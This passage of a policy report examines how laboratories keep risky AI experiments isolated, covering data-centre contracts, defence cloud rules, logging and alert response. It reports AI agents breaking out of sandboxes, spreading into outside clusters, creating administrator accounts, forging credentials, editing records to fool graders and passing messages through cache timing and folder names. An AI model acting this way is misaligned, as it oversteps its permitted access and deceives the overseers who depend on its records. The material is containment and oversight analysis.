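**Signals between separated tasks.** Agents in different microVMs shared a host but had no permitted network connection and no file they could both write to. They exchanged test secrets by changing the contents of a processor cache and measuring the effect on read times. Other tests found channels through shared storage and through competition for processor time within one container. Agents also used a cache of website security certificates in the offline copy of the web, which shows that a system built to replace live internet access can itself become a channel between tasks.

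OpenAI found most of these channels slow and difficult to use. *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) points out that network monitoring would not detect messages between two machines on the same host. OpenAI has added checks for attempts to use such channels.

The company also tightened its network restrictions and sent fixes to four open-source projects: the Linux kernel, and Kata Containers, gVisor and Moby, which run or isolate containers. Other organisations that use this software can benefit from the fixes. A hardware timing channel is harder to fix in this way because the cache is working as designed.

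Overall, OpenAI found that the agents had no easy way out that its monitors would miss. This does not mean that they could not get out, and detection helps only if the response is timely. In the DNS incident of 20 September, monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. According to Huxiu, new discoveries became much less frequent as the October testing continued. That is encouraging, but it may partly reflect the limits of the models that did the searching. OpenAI expects stronger models to find flaws it does not yet know about, and has set aside computing power to keep testing.

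### What single tenancy removes

Single tenancy removes the other customer from every leak described above. How much hardware the customer must reserve depends on the shared part.

| Shared part | What keeps other tenants off it | What remains between the laboratory's own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Processor caches, main memory and scheduling | A whole server | Timing signals between tasks on the same server |
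| GPU memory | A whole GPU, cleared before and after use | Leftover data, and faults on vulnerable cards |
| Links between accelerators | Every accelerator in the linked group | Timing signals between tasks in the group |
| Storage and the services that run the cluster | Separate systems, which a reserved server does not include | Stored messages, delays and software flaws |
| Container and virtual machine software | A whole server | Escapes to the host and to other tasks on it |

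A laboratory that mainly fears spying by another customer can solve most of the problem by renting whole servers with separate storage. This is probably a better use of money than trying to close every timing channel on a shared host.

Single tenancy does much less to stop a laboratory's own agents from cooperating. Their messages can be short, so even a slow channel may be useful. The most reliable remedy is to run one task per server and erase everything that task could have changed before the next one begins. Doing this for all of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in the July test would be extremely expensive.

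A laboratory can reserve separate servers for the workloads that would do the most harm if they cooperated. For example, a model that monitors an experiment should not share a host with the model it monitors, and an agent without internet access should not share one with an agent that has it. Tasks from the same low-risk experiment can share a server more safely, as long as researchers do not treat the tasks' results as independent.

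## Contracts for isolation in a shared data centre

A laboratory that rents whole servers still relies on the data-centre operator to keep other customers away from them. Working remotely, the laboratory usually cannot tell which switches its servers share with other customers, who has entered the room or where a failed disk has gone. The contract needs to cover whatever the laboratory cannot inspect or configure itself.

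Even the largest AI developers rent computing capacity. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reported a multibillion-dollar deal between Anthropic and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computers. The companies did not disclose the deal's precise financial terms.

### Who controls what

A laboratory needs fewer promises from the data centre operator if it owns more of the equipment. The usual division between the two is as follows, though a contract can change it.

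| What the laboratory rents | What it controls | What the operator still controls |
|---|---|---|
| A cage (a fenced-off area in a shared hall) | Its own servers, disks and internal network | The hall, guards, power, cooling and outside cables |
| A whole hall | The same, and usually who enters the hall | The building, its entrances, power and cooling |
| A dedicated cluster of bare-metal servers | The operating system and everything that runs on it | The hardware, repairs, management network and building |
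| A dedicated host in a cloud | Its virtual machines and their settings | All of that, and the software that runs virtual machines |
| Ordinary cloud capacity | Its virtual machines, accounts and data | All of that, and the choice of who shares each server |

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs the US military's networks. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sets unusually exact conditions for treating equipment in a commercial building as if it stood on military property. The equipment must be in a cage, a room or at least locked cabinets whose sides nobody can remove. An automated entry system must identify everyone who comes and goes, and the building's owner must monitor the outside with cameras and an intrusion alarm. DISA also highly recommends that the military run its own cameras and motion detectors inside, so that it doesn't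 have to rely on the owner to know who has been there.

In a cloud, the equivalent promise may be a single sentence. Microsoft's *Virtual machine sizes that provide isolation in Azure* guarantees that a virtual machine of certain sizes "is the only one running on that specific server instance". The guarantee covers the server but not the network or storage around it. It is also temporary, because Microsoft withdraws each isolated size when it retires the generation of hardware it runs on.

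Some suppliers put their own equipment in the customer's building. Oracle offers an air-gapped rack with AI accelerators, which it owns and the customer hosts for at least 48 months. The supplier may still control the machine even though the customer controls access to the building. Oracle's product page describes the rack as "remotely managed" but also says that the customer, a partner or Oracle manages it on site. For a high-risk experiment, the contract has to specify which applies, because remote management would need a connection that an air gap rules out.

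Sharing duties between two parties without clearly dividing them is a familiar danger. An example from biology is the shared drains at Pirbright, a British site from which foot-and-mouth virus probably escaped in 2007.

### Two public compute contracts

CoreWeave has filed some of its contracts with the SEC, the US regulator of listed companies. Its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, from May 2025, covers bare-metal servers, which come without CoreWeave's own cloud software. Its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta covers a wider range of cloud services and leaves CoreWeave more freedom. The public copies omit prices, deadlines and liability limits, and the OpenAI copy also omits the exhibit on security standards. Both are general computing contracts, and no contract written specifically for a high-risk AI experiment seems to be public.

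The OpenAI contract makes CoreWeave responsible for the equipment and OpenAI "solely responsible" for the environment it runs there. OpenAI would therefore be responsible if a model broke out because OpenAI had configured its sandbox badly, while CoreWeave would be responsible if an intruder got in because CoreWeave had neglected its own security standards.

Both contracts define a reserved instance as "the exclusive use of a specified amount and type of compute configuration". This definition does not identify particular machines or mention shared switches, storage or rooms, though an order form may add such details. CoreWeave can also replace OpenAI's hardware with similar hardware if the change does not harm security or performance. A laboratory that has checked the firmware of a particular server would want its contract to list serial numbers and require notice before a swap.

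**Network separation.** The main text of the OpenAI contract does not describe how CoreWeave keeps one customer's traffic apart from another's. CoreWeave does need OpenAI's written consent to change the agreed technical specifications, but this prevents it from merging OpenAI's network with another without consent only if the specifications describe a separate network.

**Access by the operator.** CoreWeave may not "access, intercept, use, share or disclose" OpenAI's data unless the law compels it, and then it must give notice first. Its technicians still repair the servers by hand. The contract's main text does not limit that work to named people or require an escort, although the unpublished security exhibit might. Under the Meta contract, CoreWeave also reserves the right to access information to investigate security risks and answer support requests.

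**Subcontractors.** Under their contract, CoreWeave needs OpenAI's written approval before it gives any core part of the service to an outside subcontractor, and it is liable for subcontractors' mistakes as if they were its own. It can use its own affiliated companies without approval. An affiliate may be in another country, so a laboratory that cares where the staff are located should require approval for affiliates too.

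CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI requires a "zero retention policy" for the customer's data. If CoreWeave ends the contract and sells the servers or gives them to a new customer, it must first remove OpenAI's technology and confidential information. Meta can ask for deletion when its contract expires, but CoreWeave then has a recovery period before it must comply. That period protects a customer who deletes something by mistake, but it also means that copies of dangerous weights exist for longer.

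**Notice of incidents.** OpenAI has up to 72 hours to tell CoreWeave about a security incident that affects CoreWeave. In July, OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours, so a notice that met this deadline could come too late. The contract also defines an incident mainly as the loss or exposure of confidential information, so a model that used rented servers to attack a third party's website might not trigger the duty to notify. A contract for high-risk work would have to add the model's own actions to the definition.

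CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta differ most on emergency shutdown. CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI's service only in listed cases, such as a court order, agreed maintenance, unpaid bills or a request from OpenAI. If OpenAI uses the servers unlawfully or breaks the acceptable-use policy, CoreWeave can claim compensation but may not end the contract for that reason. CoreWeave can suspend Meta's service "in CoreWeave's sole discretion" to protect its own network or its suppliers' networks.

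A customer in the middle of a long training run has good reason to prefer OpenAI's terms. But in July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI took eleven days to detect that agents were online. If the operator of the machines had seen this first, a clause like the one in the OpenAI contract would have let it warn the laboratory but not cut the connection on its own judgement. One compromise would be to let the operator disconnect a high-risk cluster from outside networks when it sees agreed warning signs, without touching the running machines or the data. The laboratory also needs the right to have the operator's staff cut the power at any hour.

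CoreWeave's contract with Meta forbids Meta to upload or activate malicious code without CoreWeave's written approval, and it defines such code to include "agents or programs intended to do harm". Hacking tests could easily fall under that ban. The OpenAI contract allows security and malware research on CoreWeave's systems if OpenAI takes reasonable precautions against causing an incident. OpenAI must also promptly give CoreWeave the results of any probe or penetration test of those systems. If OpenAI used CoreWeave's servers for an exercise like its October test, with models attacking the machines they run on, it would probably have to hand over what the models found. This would help CoreWeave fix the flaws, but it would also give another company a list of working attacks.

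**Remedies.** Both contracts cap most liability at sums the public copies omit. In the OpenAI contract, the cap does not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of confidentiality. In the Meta contract, a breach of the privacy and security sections does not count as a breach of confidentiality, so the cap usually still applies when poor security exposes Meta's data. The OpenAI contract also lists costs that CoreWeave must treat as direct damage, including notifying people whose data has leaked and monitoring their credit for up to a year. These costs relate to leaks of personal records, and the list does not include the value of a stolen model.

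### Impact Levels 5 and 6

US defence rules go further than these commercial contracts because they fix the terms of separation in advance. DISA sorts cloud services into Impact Levels by the sensitivity of the information they hold. Level 2 is for public or nearly public information, and Level 4 is for information that is controlled but not secret. Levels 5 and 6 are closest to what a high-risk experiment would need.

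| | Impact Level 5 | Impact Level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | More sensitive unclassified information, including national security systems | Information classified up to Secret |
| Tenants who may share the hardware | Federal bodies and contractors working for them | The same, for Secret work |
| Separation between those tenants | Software is enough | Software is enough |
| Separation from everyone else | Physical | Physical, in a facility approved for classified work |
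| Operator's staff with access | US citizens, nationals and other "US persons", such as permanent residents | US citizens with a security clearance |
| Used storage devices | Operator purges or destroys them | Operator may not reuse them at a lower classification |

At Level 5, DISA applies physical separation to servers, storage and the network, but it includes the room only at Level 6. A Level 5 server may therefore stand in the same hall as a commercial customer's. The guide is inconsistent on this point, because DISA also writes in a general passage that Levels 2, 4 and 5 do not necessarily need physical separation from other unclassified clouds. DISA notes that the Level 5 rules are under review.

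At both levels, two government tenants can share one server with only software between them, so the timing channels and virtual machine escapes that researchers have found would still be possible. A laboratory that copied Level 6 unchanged would keep outsiders off its machines but would not separate an unsafe experiment from its other work.

A supplier can meet the same level in different ways. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) in Azure Government*, the company reserves some regions for the Defense Department, which provides Level 5 separation automatically. In its general government regions, some services need extra configuration to reach the same isolation, so a customer who signs up for a Level 5 cloud but forgets those settings won't get Level 5 separation.

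Physical separation also has a legal purpose. If police seize a storage device because of one customer's crime, they also take the data of every other customer who shares it. DISA lists this among the risks of sharing hardware with non-government tenants, and requires the operator to be able to isolate one customer's data for investigators without releasing anyone else's.

### How a rule becomes a duty that somebody checks

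A guide does not bind a company by itself. The Defense Department makes it binding in several steps:

1. An outside assessor checks the cloud service against the guide. The assessor needs accreditation from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting cloud services.
2. DISA reviews the findings and may grant a provisional authorisation for a certain Impact Level.
3. The military customer's own security official examines the particular system and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.
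4. The contract includes a standard clause that obliges the supplier to follow the guide and to put the same clause in its subcontracts for cloud services.
5. The supplier scans for vulnerabilities every month, undergoes an assessment every year and gives 30 days' notice of significant changes.
6. If the supplier stops complying, DISA can revoke the authorisation. A supplier that will not or cannot correct the fault may then be in breach of contract.

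The standard clause is *252.239-7010 Cloud Computing Services* (2023), from the Defense Department's purchasing rules, known as DFARS. It gives the government "physical access to any Contractor facility with Government data" for audits and inspections. The supplier must keep government data in the United States unless it has written permission to move the data. After an incident, the supplier must preserve copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days. It must also promptly report any outside request for the data, including a warrant from another US agency.

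The general clause leaves the terms for a particular system to the customer. Under rule V-259888, as listed on cyber.trackr.live, a website that catalogues these requirements, the military customer must write any compensating controls into the supplier's contract. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025), the companion guide for customers, has a table of security controls the contract should address. A customer that wants something the supplier's authorisation does not cover, such as a guaranteed shutdown time, has to ask for it in writing.

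A contract can also keep an outdated rule in force. The DFARS clause applies the version of the guide that was current when the government asked for bids, unless the contracting officer authorises another. DISA published Version 1, Release 2 in January 2025, and by August 2026 the guide had reached Release 7. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026) says this release requires more information from suppliers about their staff and their access to systems. Two customers of the same cloud may therefore have contracts with different security requirements. A laboratory's contract could require the current version of a standard and set a deadline for adopting each change.

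### Microsoft's digital escorts

The defence system has assessors, annual reviews and a right of inspection, but for about ten years it missed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, revealed the practice in 2025. The department required people who handled sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft had a "digital escort", an American with a security clearance, supervise each foreign engineer's work.

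The escorts often lacked the technical skill to judge what the engineers were doing, including whether the commands they typed were safe. Many were former military personnel whom the employer chose because they already had a clearance, and some worked for a staffing company.

Microsoft says it disclosed the arrangement and the government approved it. Its February 2025 security plan mentioned escorts for "non-screened personnel" about two-thirds of the way through 125 pages, but did not say that these people could be foreigners working in China. DISA reviewed and accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Defense Department, called this a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

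The annual assessment did not alert the department to the practice either. Microsoft hired and paid the assessor, Kratos, as the government's process allows. A former Microsoft employee told ProPublica that the company was paying for the outcome it wanted. Kratos strongly denied this and pointed to its accreditation for impartiality. Even an honest assessor might have missed the problem if its job was only to check that the escorts existed, not whether they were effective.

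According to ProPublica, Pentagon officials under three presidents did not notice that Microsoft was using China-based engineers on the department's cloud systems. Microsoft stopped doing so in July 2025, after the first report. Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025) describes the rules that followed in September. Only people from "non-adversarial countries" may now work on these systems, and an escort must be technically qualified in the system concerned. ProPublica reported that suppliers must also log who escorted whom, the escorted person's country, the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

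ProPublica described a serious risk but no proven theft, and the two sides still disagree about what Microsoft had disclosed. The case is still a good guide to drafting contracts. A clause that only requires an "escort" gives an AI cluster almost no protection, because a repair technician may know far more than the guard. The laboratory should specify what the escort must understand, whether the visitor may type or only watch, where the visitor is, and who keeps the record.

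### DORA's audit and exit clauses

Private companies can demand comparable rights, and in European finance the law requires them to. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets out what banks, insurers and other financial firms must include in contracts with their technology suppliers. Each contract must state where the supplier will provide the service and keep the data, and how the customer gets its data back if the contract ends or the supplier fails. The supplier must also help when an incident affects the service.

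The rules are stricter when the service supports a critical or important function. The bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator then have unrestricted rights to enter, inspect and audit, and the supplier must cooperate. In a shared data centre, one customer's inspection can expose another's secrets, so DORA allows the parties to agree on another form of assurance where an inspection would affect other customers' rights. That exception is sensible, but it would protect a laboratory least in the most heavily shared buildings, where the laboratory most needs to inspect for itself.

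DORA also requires an exit plan with a transition period, during which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere. The OpenAI contract has a similar period after termination. Both periods provide continuity, which a bank needs because its customers use their accounts every day. A laboratory leaving a site after a dangerous experiment may instead want to stop at once, remove the weights and wipe the machines. The US defence guide offers a useful method, in which the customer encrypts its stored data with keys that only it controls and destroys the keys when it leaves. This makes any encrypted copies the operator still has unreadable, and the customer doesn't need the operator's help to do it.

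DORA shows that large cloud companies can accept inspection by customers and regulators as a normal condition of business, although it does not cover an AI laboratory merely because the laboratory rents computers.

### What certificates and safety policies leave out

Many customers accept a certificate instead of inspecting for themselves. The OpenAI contract, for example, requires CoreWeave to at least match industry standards for similar cloud services, and names SOC 2 and ISO among them. SOC 2 is a type of auditor's report on a company's controls, and ISO is the international standards body.

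In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation examined whether such standards suit sites that train frontier models. It reviewed SOC 2, the security standard ISO 27001, several NIST frameworks and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It found that the standards work well for ordinary data centres but were not designed for AI training.

Two of the gaps it found directly affect contracts. The standards do not define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical assets, so an operator could pass an audit without giving them special protection. The standards also lack agreed terms for events such as the theft of weights or the sabotage of a training run. If a contract's duty to report depends on a standard's definition of an incident, the operator and the laboratory may disagree about whether one has happened.

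The foundation concludes that laboratories and operators currently have to treat an AI site like any other data centre or improvise their own controls. It recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and recording where AI hardware needs more. A laboratory could attach such a list to its contract now, without waiting for a new certificate. A shared site, which the foundation did not study, has all of these gaps plus the problems of sharing.

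AI developers also make security promises in their published plans for managing severe risks, known as safety frameworks, but these are a poor substitute for contract terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The criteria are demanding, and the scores cover only what companies wrote. Still, Stelling and colleagues found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" were common even for decisions as serious as a pause in development.

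Some of these frameworks now have legal force. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a large developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Precise promises are easier to break than vague ones, so the law may give companies a reason to put less in their frameworks. A framework also binds only the developer. If a laboratory promises the public that it will isolate dangerous models and then runs them in a rented data hall, the landlord is not bound by that promise unless the lease repeats it.

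### Late discovery, damages and foreign law

A customer can enforce a contract only after it learns of a breach. In Microsoft's case, learning of it would have taken about a decade. Copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, so a laboratory might never learn that an operator's employee had stolen a copy.

Money is also a weak remedy, because damages cannot bring back a leaked model. If someone then uses the model to attack a hospital, the hospital may have trouble claiming under the contract because it is not a party to it. Large liability still gives the operator a reason to spend money on guards and training before anything leaks, but that incentive is limited if the contract caps damages well below the harm a leak could do.

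Governments can override a contract. Both CoreWeave contracts allow disclosure when the law compels it, and require a warning to the customer only where the law permits one. Chinese law gives officials broad authority to collect data, which is why experts told ProPublica that the engineers' location mattered whatever their employer had promised. US authorities can also use the CLOUD Act of 2018 to require a provider subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad.

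Keeping the hardware in one country only partly settles which country's law applies. DISA also requires the facility to be under the exclusive legal jurisdiction of the United States, and the supplier to keep an up-to-date list of every place where the data could be. Customers must check the supplier's terms for any sign that another country's law applies. These rules suit a government that wants its own law to govern. A British or French laboratory would find it harder to get the same result from an American cloud company, even with servers in London or Paris.

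### Promises a tenant can verify

Supporters of contractual isolation can reply that a tenant with a right of access and some technical checks can test many promises while the experiment is running, without waiting until a breach is discovered.

| Promise | What the tenant can check | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else uses these servers | Serial numbers, unannounced visits and attestation | Shared equipment elsewhere in the building |
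| The network is separate | The cables, and whether forbidden connections fail | A change made after the check |
| Visitors always have an escort | The tenant's own cameras and door records | Remote work by the operator's administrators |
| The operator deletes all data | Destruction of keys and disks in front of a witness | Unencrypted copies from an earlier date |
| Data stays in one country | The list of sites, and the location of its own servers | Access by staff in another country |

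The checks work best for physical facts that change slowly, such as a server's serial number or the route of a cable, which a visitor can inspect. They work worst for what people have seen or copied, and for access that leaves no physical trace in the room. In the Irregular cases, trying to reach an outside address before each test would probably have exposed the unintended internet connection within seconds, which no contract clause about network separation could have done.

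Inspection has drawbacks. Every auditor who enters a secure hall is another person to vet, and a tenant that scans the operator's network might disturb other customers. Operators can reasonably insist on notice for most visits. But notice gives a dishonest operator time to hide problems, so a laboratory with dangerous work should negotiate for at least a few unannounced visits a year, limited to its own space and the equipment that serves it.

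A laboratory can also reduce the number of the operator's promises it has to check. If it owns the network switch in its cage, it does not depend on the operator to configure one. If it holds the encryption keys, anyone who serves a court order on the operator gets only unreadable files from storage, although the weights may still be exposed in memory while the model runs. Each of these measures moves a task from the operator to the laboratory, which then needs staff who can do it well. For a small evaluator with a few specialists, a competent operator under a strict contract may be safer.

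## Separate logs and proof that isolation held

A tenant that inspects its operator's locks and cables should record what it finds, so that it later has evidence of whether the experiment stayed isolated. A laboratory with its own building needs the same evidence. Most of it comes from logs, the records that computers, network equipment and door systems make as events happen.

### What the logs have to record

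US federal agencies choose their security measures from a catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Each log entry must establish what kind of event occurred, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and who or what was involved. Recording everything can slow a system down, so each organisation chooses which events to log and must explain why they are enough to investigate an incident afterwards.

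A high-risk experiment needs at least five kinds of record:

| What to record | Where to record it | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Code the model runs, with the full commands | The machine that hosts the sandbox | What the model was trying to do |
| Connections it tries, including blocked ones | A firewall or switch outside the sandbox | Whether it probed the boundary |
| Files that cross the boundary | The transfer point | What may have leaked, and how much |
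| People who enter, and their escorts | The door system and cameras | Who could have touched the machines |
| The state of each barrier | A separate checking system | Whether the barrier was working during the run |

Blocked connections can give early warning of an escape, though they are easy to leave out of logs. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents tried and failed to get out through its rebuilt package service in July about 35 hours before they first succeeded.

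The log also has to identify which run did what. OpenAI's agents had used one shared login for the package service, and a shared account's name alone cannot distinguish one run from thousands of others. Giving each run its own login solves this. The clocks on different systems also have to agree. If the door system's clock is ten minutes slow, an investigator may conclude that a technician entered before a cable came loose when the technician actually entered afterwards.

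In a rented hall, the operator usually holds the door records and the laboratory holds the logs of the model's commands. NIST warns that when a request passes between organisations, often only the first system records who made it, and later systems record only that it came from someone authorised. NIST suggests covering shared logs in the agreement between the organisations, which for a laboratory would be its contract with the operator.

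### Keeping logs out of the model's reach

A model that can edit the log can remove the evidence of its escape. In July, OpenAI's agents tried to alter their records, mostly to deceive automated graders rather than human reviewers, as far as OpenAI could tell. But the agents also gained control of internal systems, and on 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Administrators can often delete the logs on the machines they run, so a record that exists only on a compromised machine is weak evidence of what happened there.

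NIST's basic rule is to protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion. Organisations can add stricter measures, and the most important for a high-risk experiment is to store the logs on a physically separate system, so that an intruder who takes over the experiment's machines does not also get the logs. NIST also suggests running a different operating system on the log server. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents took control of a machine through a recently published flaw in its Linux kernel, and a log server with the same kernel could have had the same flaw.

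The log server needs a connection to the machines whose activity it records. In the supercomputer design that Guo and Tomlinson start from, auditing is in the management zone, separate from the computing zone where jobs run. But the management zone also contains the job scheduler and the name-lookup service, which other machines may need to contact. A laboratory should therefore separate the log server from the rest of that zone and let it accept new entries from the experiment but no commands.

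Write-once storage, such as recordable discs, prevents anyone from changing a log entry after it is recorded. NIST does not count tapes or USB drives with a write-protection switch as write-once, since somebody can turn the switch off. A model that controls the program producing the entries can still write false ones, so a firewall outside the sandbox provides a more reliable record of the model's connections than the sandbox itself.

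Digital signatures help a reviewer detect changes to logs in any kind of storage. The logging system calculates a short fingerprint of the entries and signs it with a secret key. If someone later edits an entry, the log no longer matches the signed fingerprint. The key has to stay out of the experiment's reach. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained the key that the package service used to sign administrator credentials, and made their own credentials.

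Staff can also tamper with logs. NIST notes that administrators whose own actions are logged may switch off logging or edit the entries, so it recommends that only a small group manage the logs and that others have read-only access. An organisation can require two people to approve any deletion, and rotate the pairs to make collusion harder. NIST also suggests comparing logins with door records. This would work especially well at an SL5 site, where staff can log in only from inside a Red Zone, so an account that is active while its owner is at home is a clear warning.

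Finally, the logging system may fail or run out of space, particularly if thousands of agents are generating entries. NIST lets organisations decide whether to overwrite the oldest entries, stop recording or shut the system down. For a high-risk experiment, shutting down is the best choice unless a backup logging system can take over, because the laboratory cannot show that an unrecorded run stayed contained. A full disk could then halt a training run of several weeks, so the laboratory needs a warning well before the disk fills.

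### Getting records past the boundary

Someone outside the experiment has to read the logs, because the staff running it may overlook their own mistakes. But every log export is a path out of the isolated network, and the logs of a hacking test may contain working attacks, passwords or keys. Singh and colleagues advise scanning logs for such secrets.

Stored records can also help the next model that finds them. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage, and used them to regain administrator access.

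The simplest way to export logs is to stream them continuously through a data diode, but the diode does not filter out dangerous content. It also has to be fast enough to carry the logs. Anthropic's search in July covered about 141,000 transcripts, which would fill 14 gigabytes at a hypothetical 100,000 characters each. A small model's weights may take up only 8 gigabytes, so a connection that can export full transcripts can also export a small model.

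The computers that receive the logs also need protection, because the model wrote much of the text they process. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any software that a model's output could compromise.

A filter can reduce the stream to fixed-format entries that give, for example, the time, the barrier concerned and the amount of data. It should pass only values that the monitoring equipment produces itself, because any field the model can fill in may carry a message. OpenAI's agents communicated through folder names in July. But with this filter, people outside lose the detail they need to understand an alert. NIST allows log summaries but requires the original entries and their order to stay unchanged, so the laboratory has to keep the full record inside.

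Reviewers can instead enter the isolated site, read the full logs there and release only what they approve. A NIST control for this kind of release ties the reviewer's identity to the approved file and checks at the exit that nobody has changed the file since. But at ten minutes each, 141,000 transcripts would take one person about 12 years of full-time reading. An AI model can read them much faster, but somebody then has to check the model's work.

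These methods work better together. A laboratory can keep the complete logs inside on write-once storage, send out short alerts in a fixed format and have people approve anything longer. It can also export a signed fingerprint of the logs every hour. A common type is 256 bits long, so a day's fingerprints total 768 bytes and reveal almost nothing about the contents. An auditor who later visits the site can use them to confirm that nobody has rewritten the logs, though not that the entries were accurate when they were written.

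### From an alert to a decision

Logging an event does not ensure that anyone responds to it well. On 27 June, the day after agents took over OpenAI's package service, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program probes the computers around it for ways in. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. According to OpenAI, they also found that the activity included using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems.

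The responders had already identified two main features of the July attack, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Two days later, agents ran their own code on the service for the first time. Responders did not discover the takeover until 5 July.

One possible reason for the advice is that a hacking test produces suspicious traffic even when it goes to plan. A laboratory therefore has to decide in advance which activity falls outside the test, such as a port sweep of its own network rather than of the practice targets. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

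The rules OpenAI published on 18 August leave less room for that kind of judgement. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the pause as a requirement, which is slightly stronger than OpenAI's wording.

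The most useful change is to stop a run after an alert unless staff can show that the alert was false. In June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

Even if everyone meets both deadlines, a model may have an hour to act after the system detects its behaviour. A response within an hour would have interrupted the July attack, which took hours to spread across Hugging Face's clusters, but a single harmful command takes seconds. People may also respond too slowly, as in September's DNS incident, when the run continued for hours after the alert. OpenAI has been working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

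The rules cover reinforcement learning and tests with tools for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, they cover any use with tools. OpenAI had previously monitored mainly its internal coding agents and frontier training runs, and did not cover all work in which models used tools. It reports that the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the system after studying the incident, so catching a new kind of problem would be stronger evidence that it works.

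Monitoring uses extra computing equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference computing it covers, though the figure varies widely between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate how much computing the monitoring uses overall. If a laboratory monitored half of its inference computing, for example, monitoring would add about 10 per cent to its total inference computing.

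### Evidence that a barrier was active

A log with no alerts may mean that nothing crossed the barrier, or that the barrier and its sensors were off. In their June 2026 paper on AI sandboxes, Singh and colleagues therefore require a containment claim to come with a record that the relevant control was active during the run. The record has to connect the settings researchers tested with a response they observed, so a network diagram or a list of intended firewall settings is not enough. For an emergency stop, the record would include what triggered the stop, how long it took and the final state of the equipment.

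Irregular's tests lacked this kind of evidence. Trying to reach an outside address before a test can expose a connection that somebody left open, but it can't detect a fault that develops later. The laboratory should therefore repeat the attempt throughout the run and log every result. OpenAI is adding automated checks that regularly test whether its controls work.

Singh and colleagues also propose a way to decide how strong a claim the records can support. They define 15 dimensions of evidence, including containment, observability (whether the records capture what matters) and reproducibility. Each gets a grade of Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent, and unclear evidence counts as Absent. For a claim *D*, let Rel(*D*) be the dimensions that the claim cannot do without, and let *e*(*d*) be the grade for dimension *d*. The highest grade the claim can have is then the lowest of those grades:

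*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), over all *d* in Rel(*D*)

One of their examples is an agent that performs well on simulated websites and tools. The logs are complete and other researchers can rerun the test, so observability and reproducibility are rated Strong. But the test provides no evidence that permission controls would contain the agent if it had real accounts. Containment is therefore rated Absent, and so is support for the claim that the agent would be safe with real accounts. The logs can still support the narrower claim that the agent completed its tasks with the access it had in the test.

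Under this rule, the claim that a model never reached the internet depends on containment as well as observability, so even a perfect transcript of the model's commands cannot make up for missing firewall records.

Tampering with the records matters most when it raises the lowest grade, because that makes the whole claim look stronger than it is. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues recommend unalterable logs, linked fingerprints, separate roles for the people involved and a test plan fixed in advance. They acknowledge that an honest but biased reviewer can still draw the wrong conclusion from intact records.

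Singh and colleagues based the framework on existing literature, with an emphasis on robots and industrial systems, and ran no new experiments. They warn that Strong grades on every dimension do not prove a system safe. The hardest part is deciding which dimensions a claim depends on. They forbid dropping a dimension because its grade is inconvenient, but a laboratory that assesses its own experiment has an incentive to do so.

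### Outside assessors and auditors

An outside assessor has less reason than the laboratory itself to overlook weak evidence. OpenAI has supported outside tests of unfinished models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these covered areas such as deception and hacking skills. These tests measure the model, so an assessor also needs access to the laboratory's systems and logs to check whether a barrier held.

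Early in 2026, outside reviewers saw more than the public did, but only what the companies gave them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of an Anthropic risk report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is useful because readers cannot judge redactions themselves.

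The agreements of October and November go further by placing assessors inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models.

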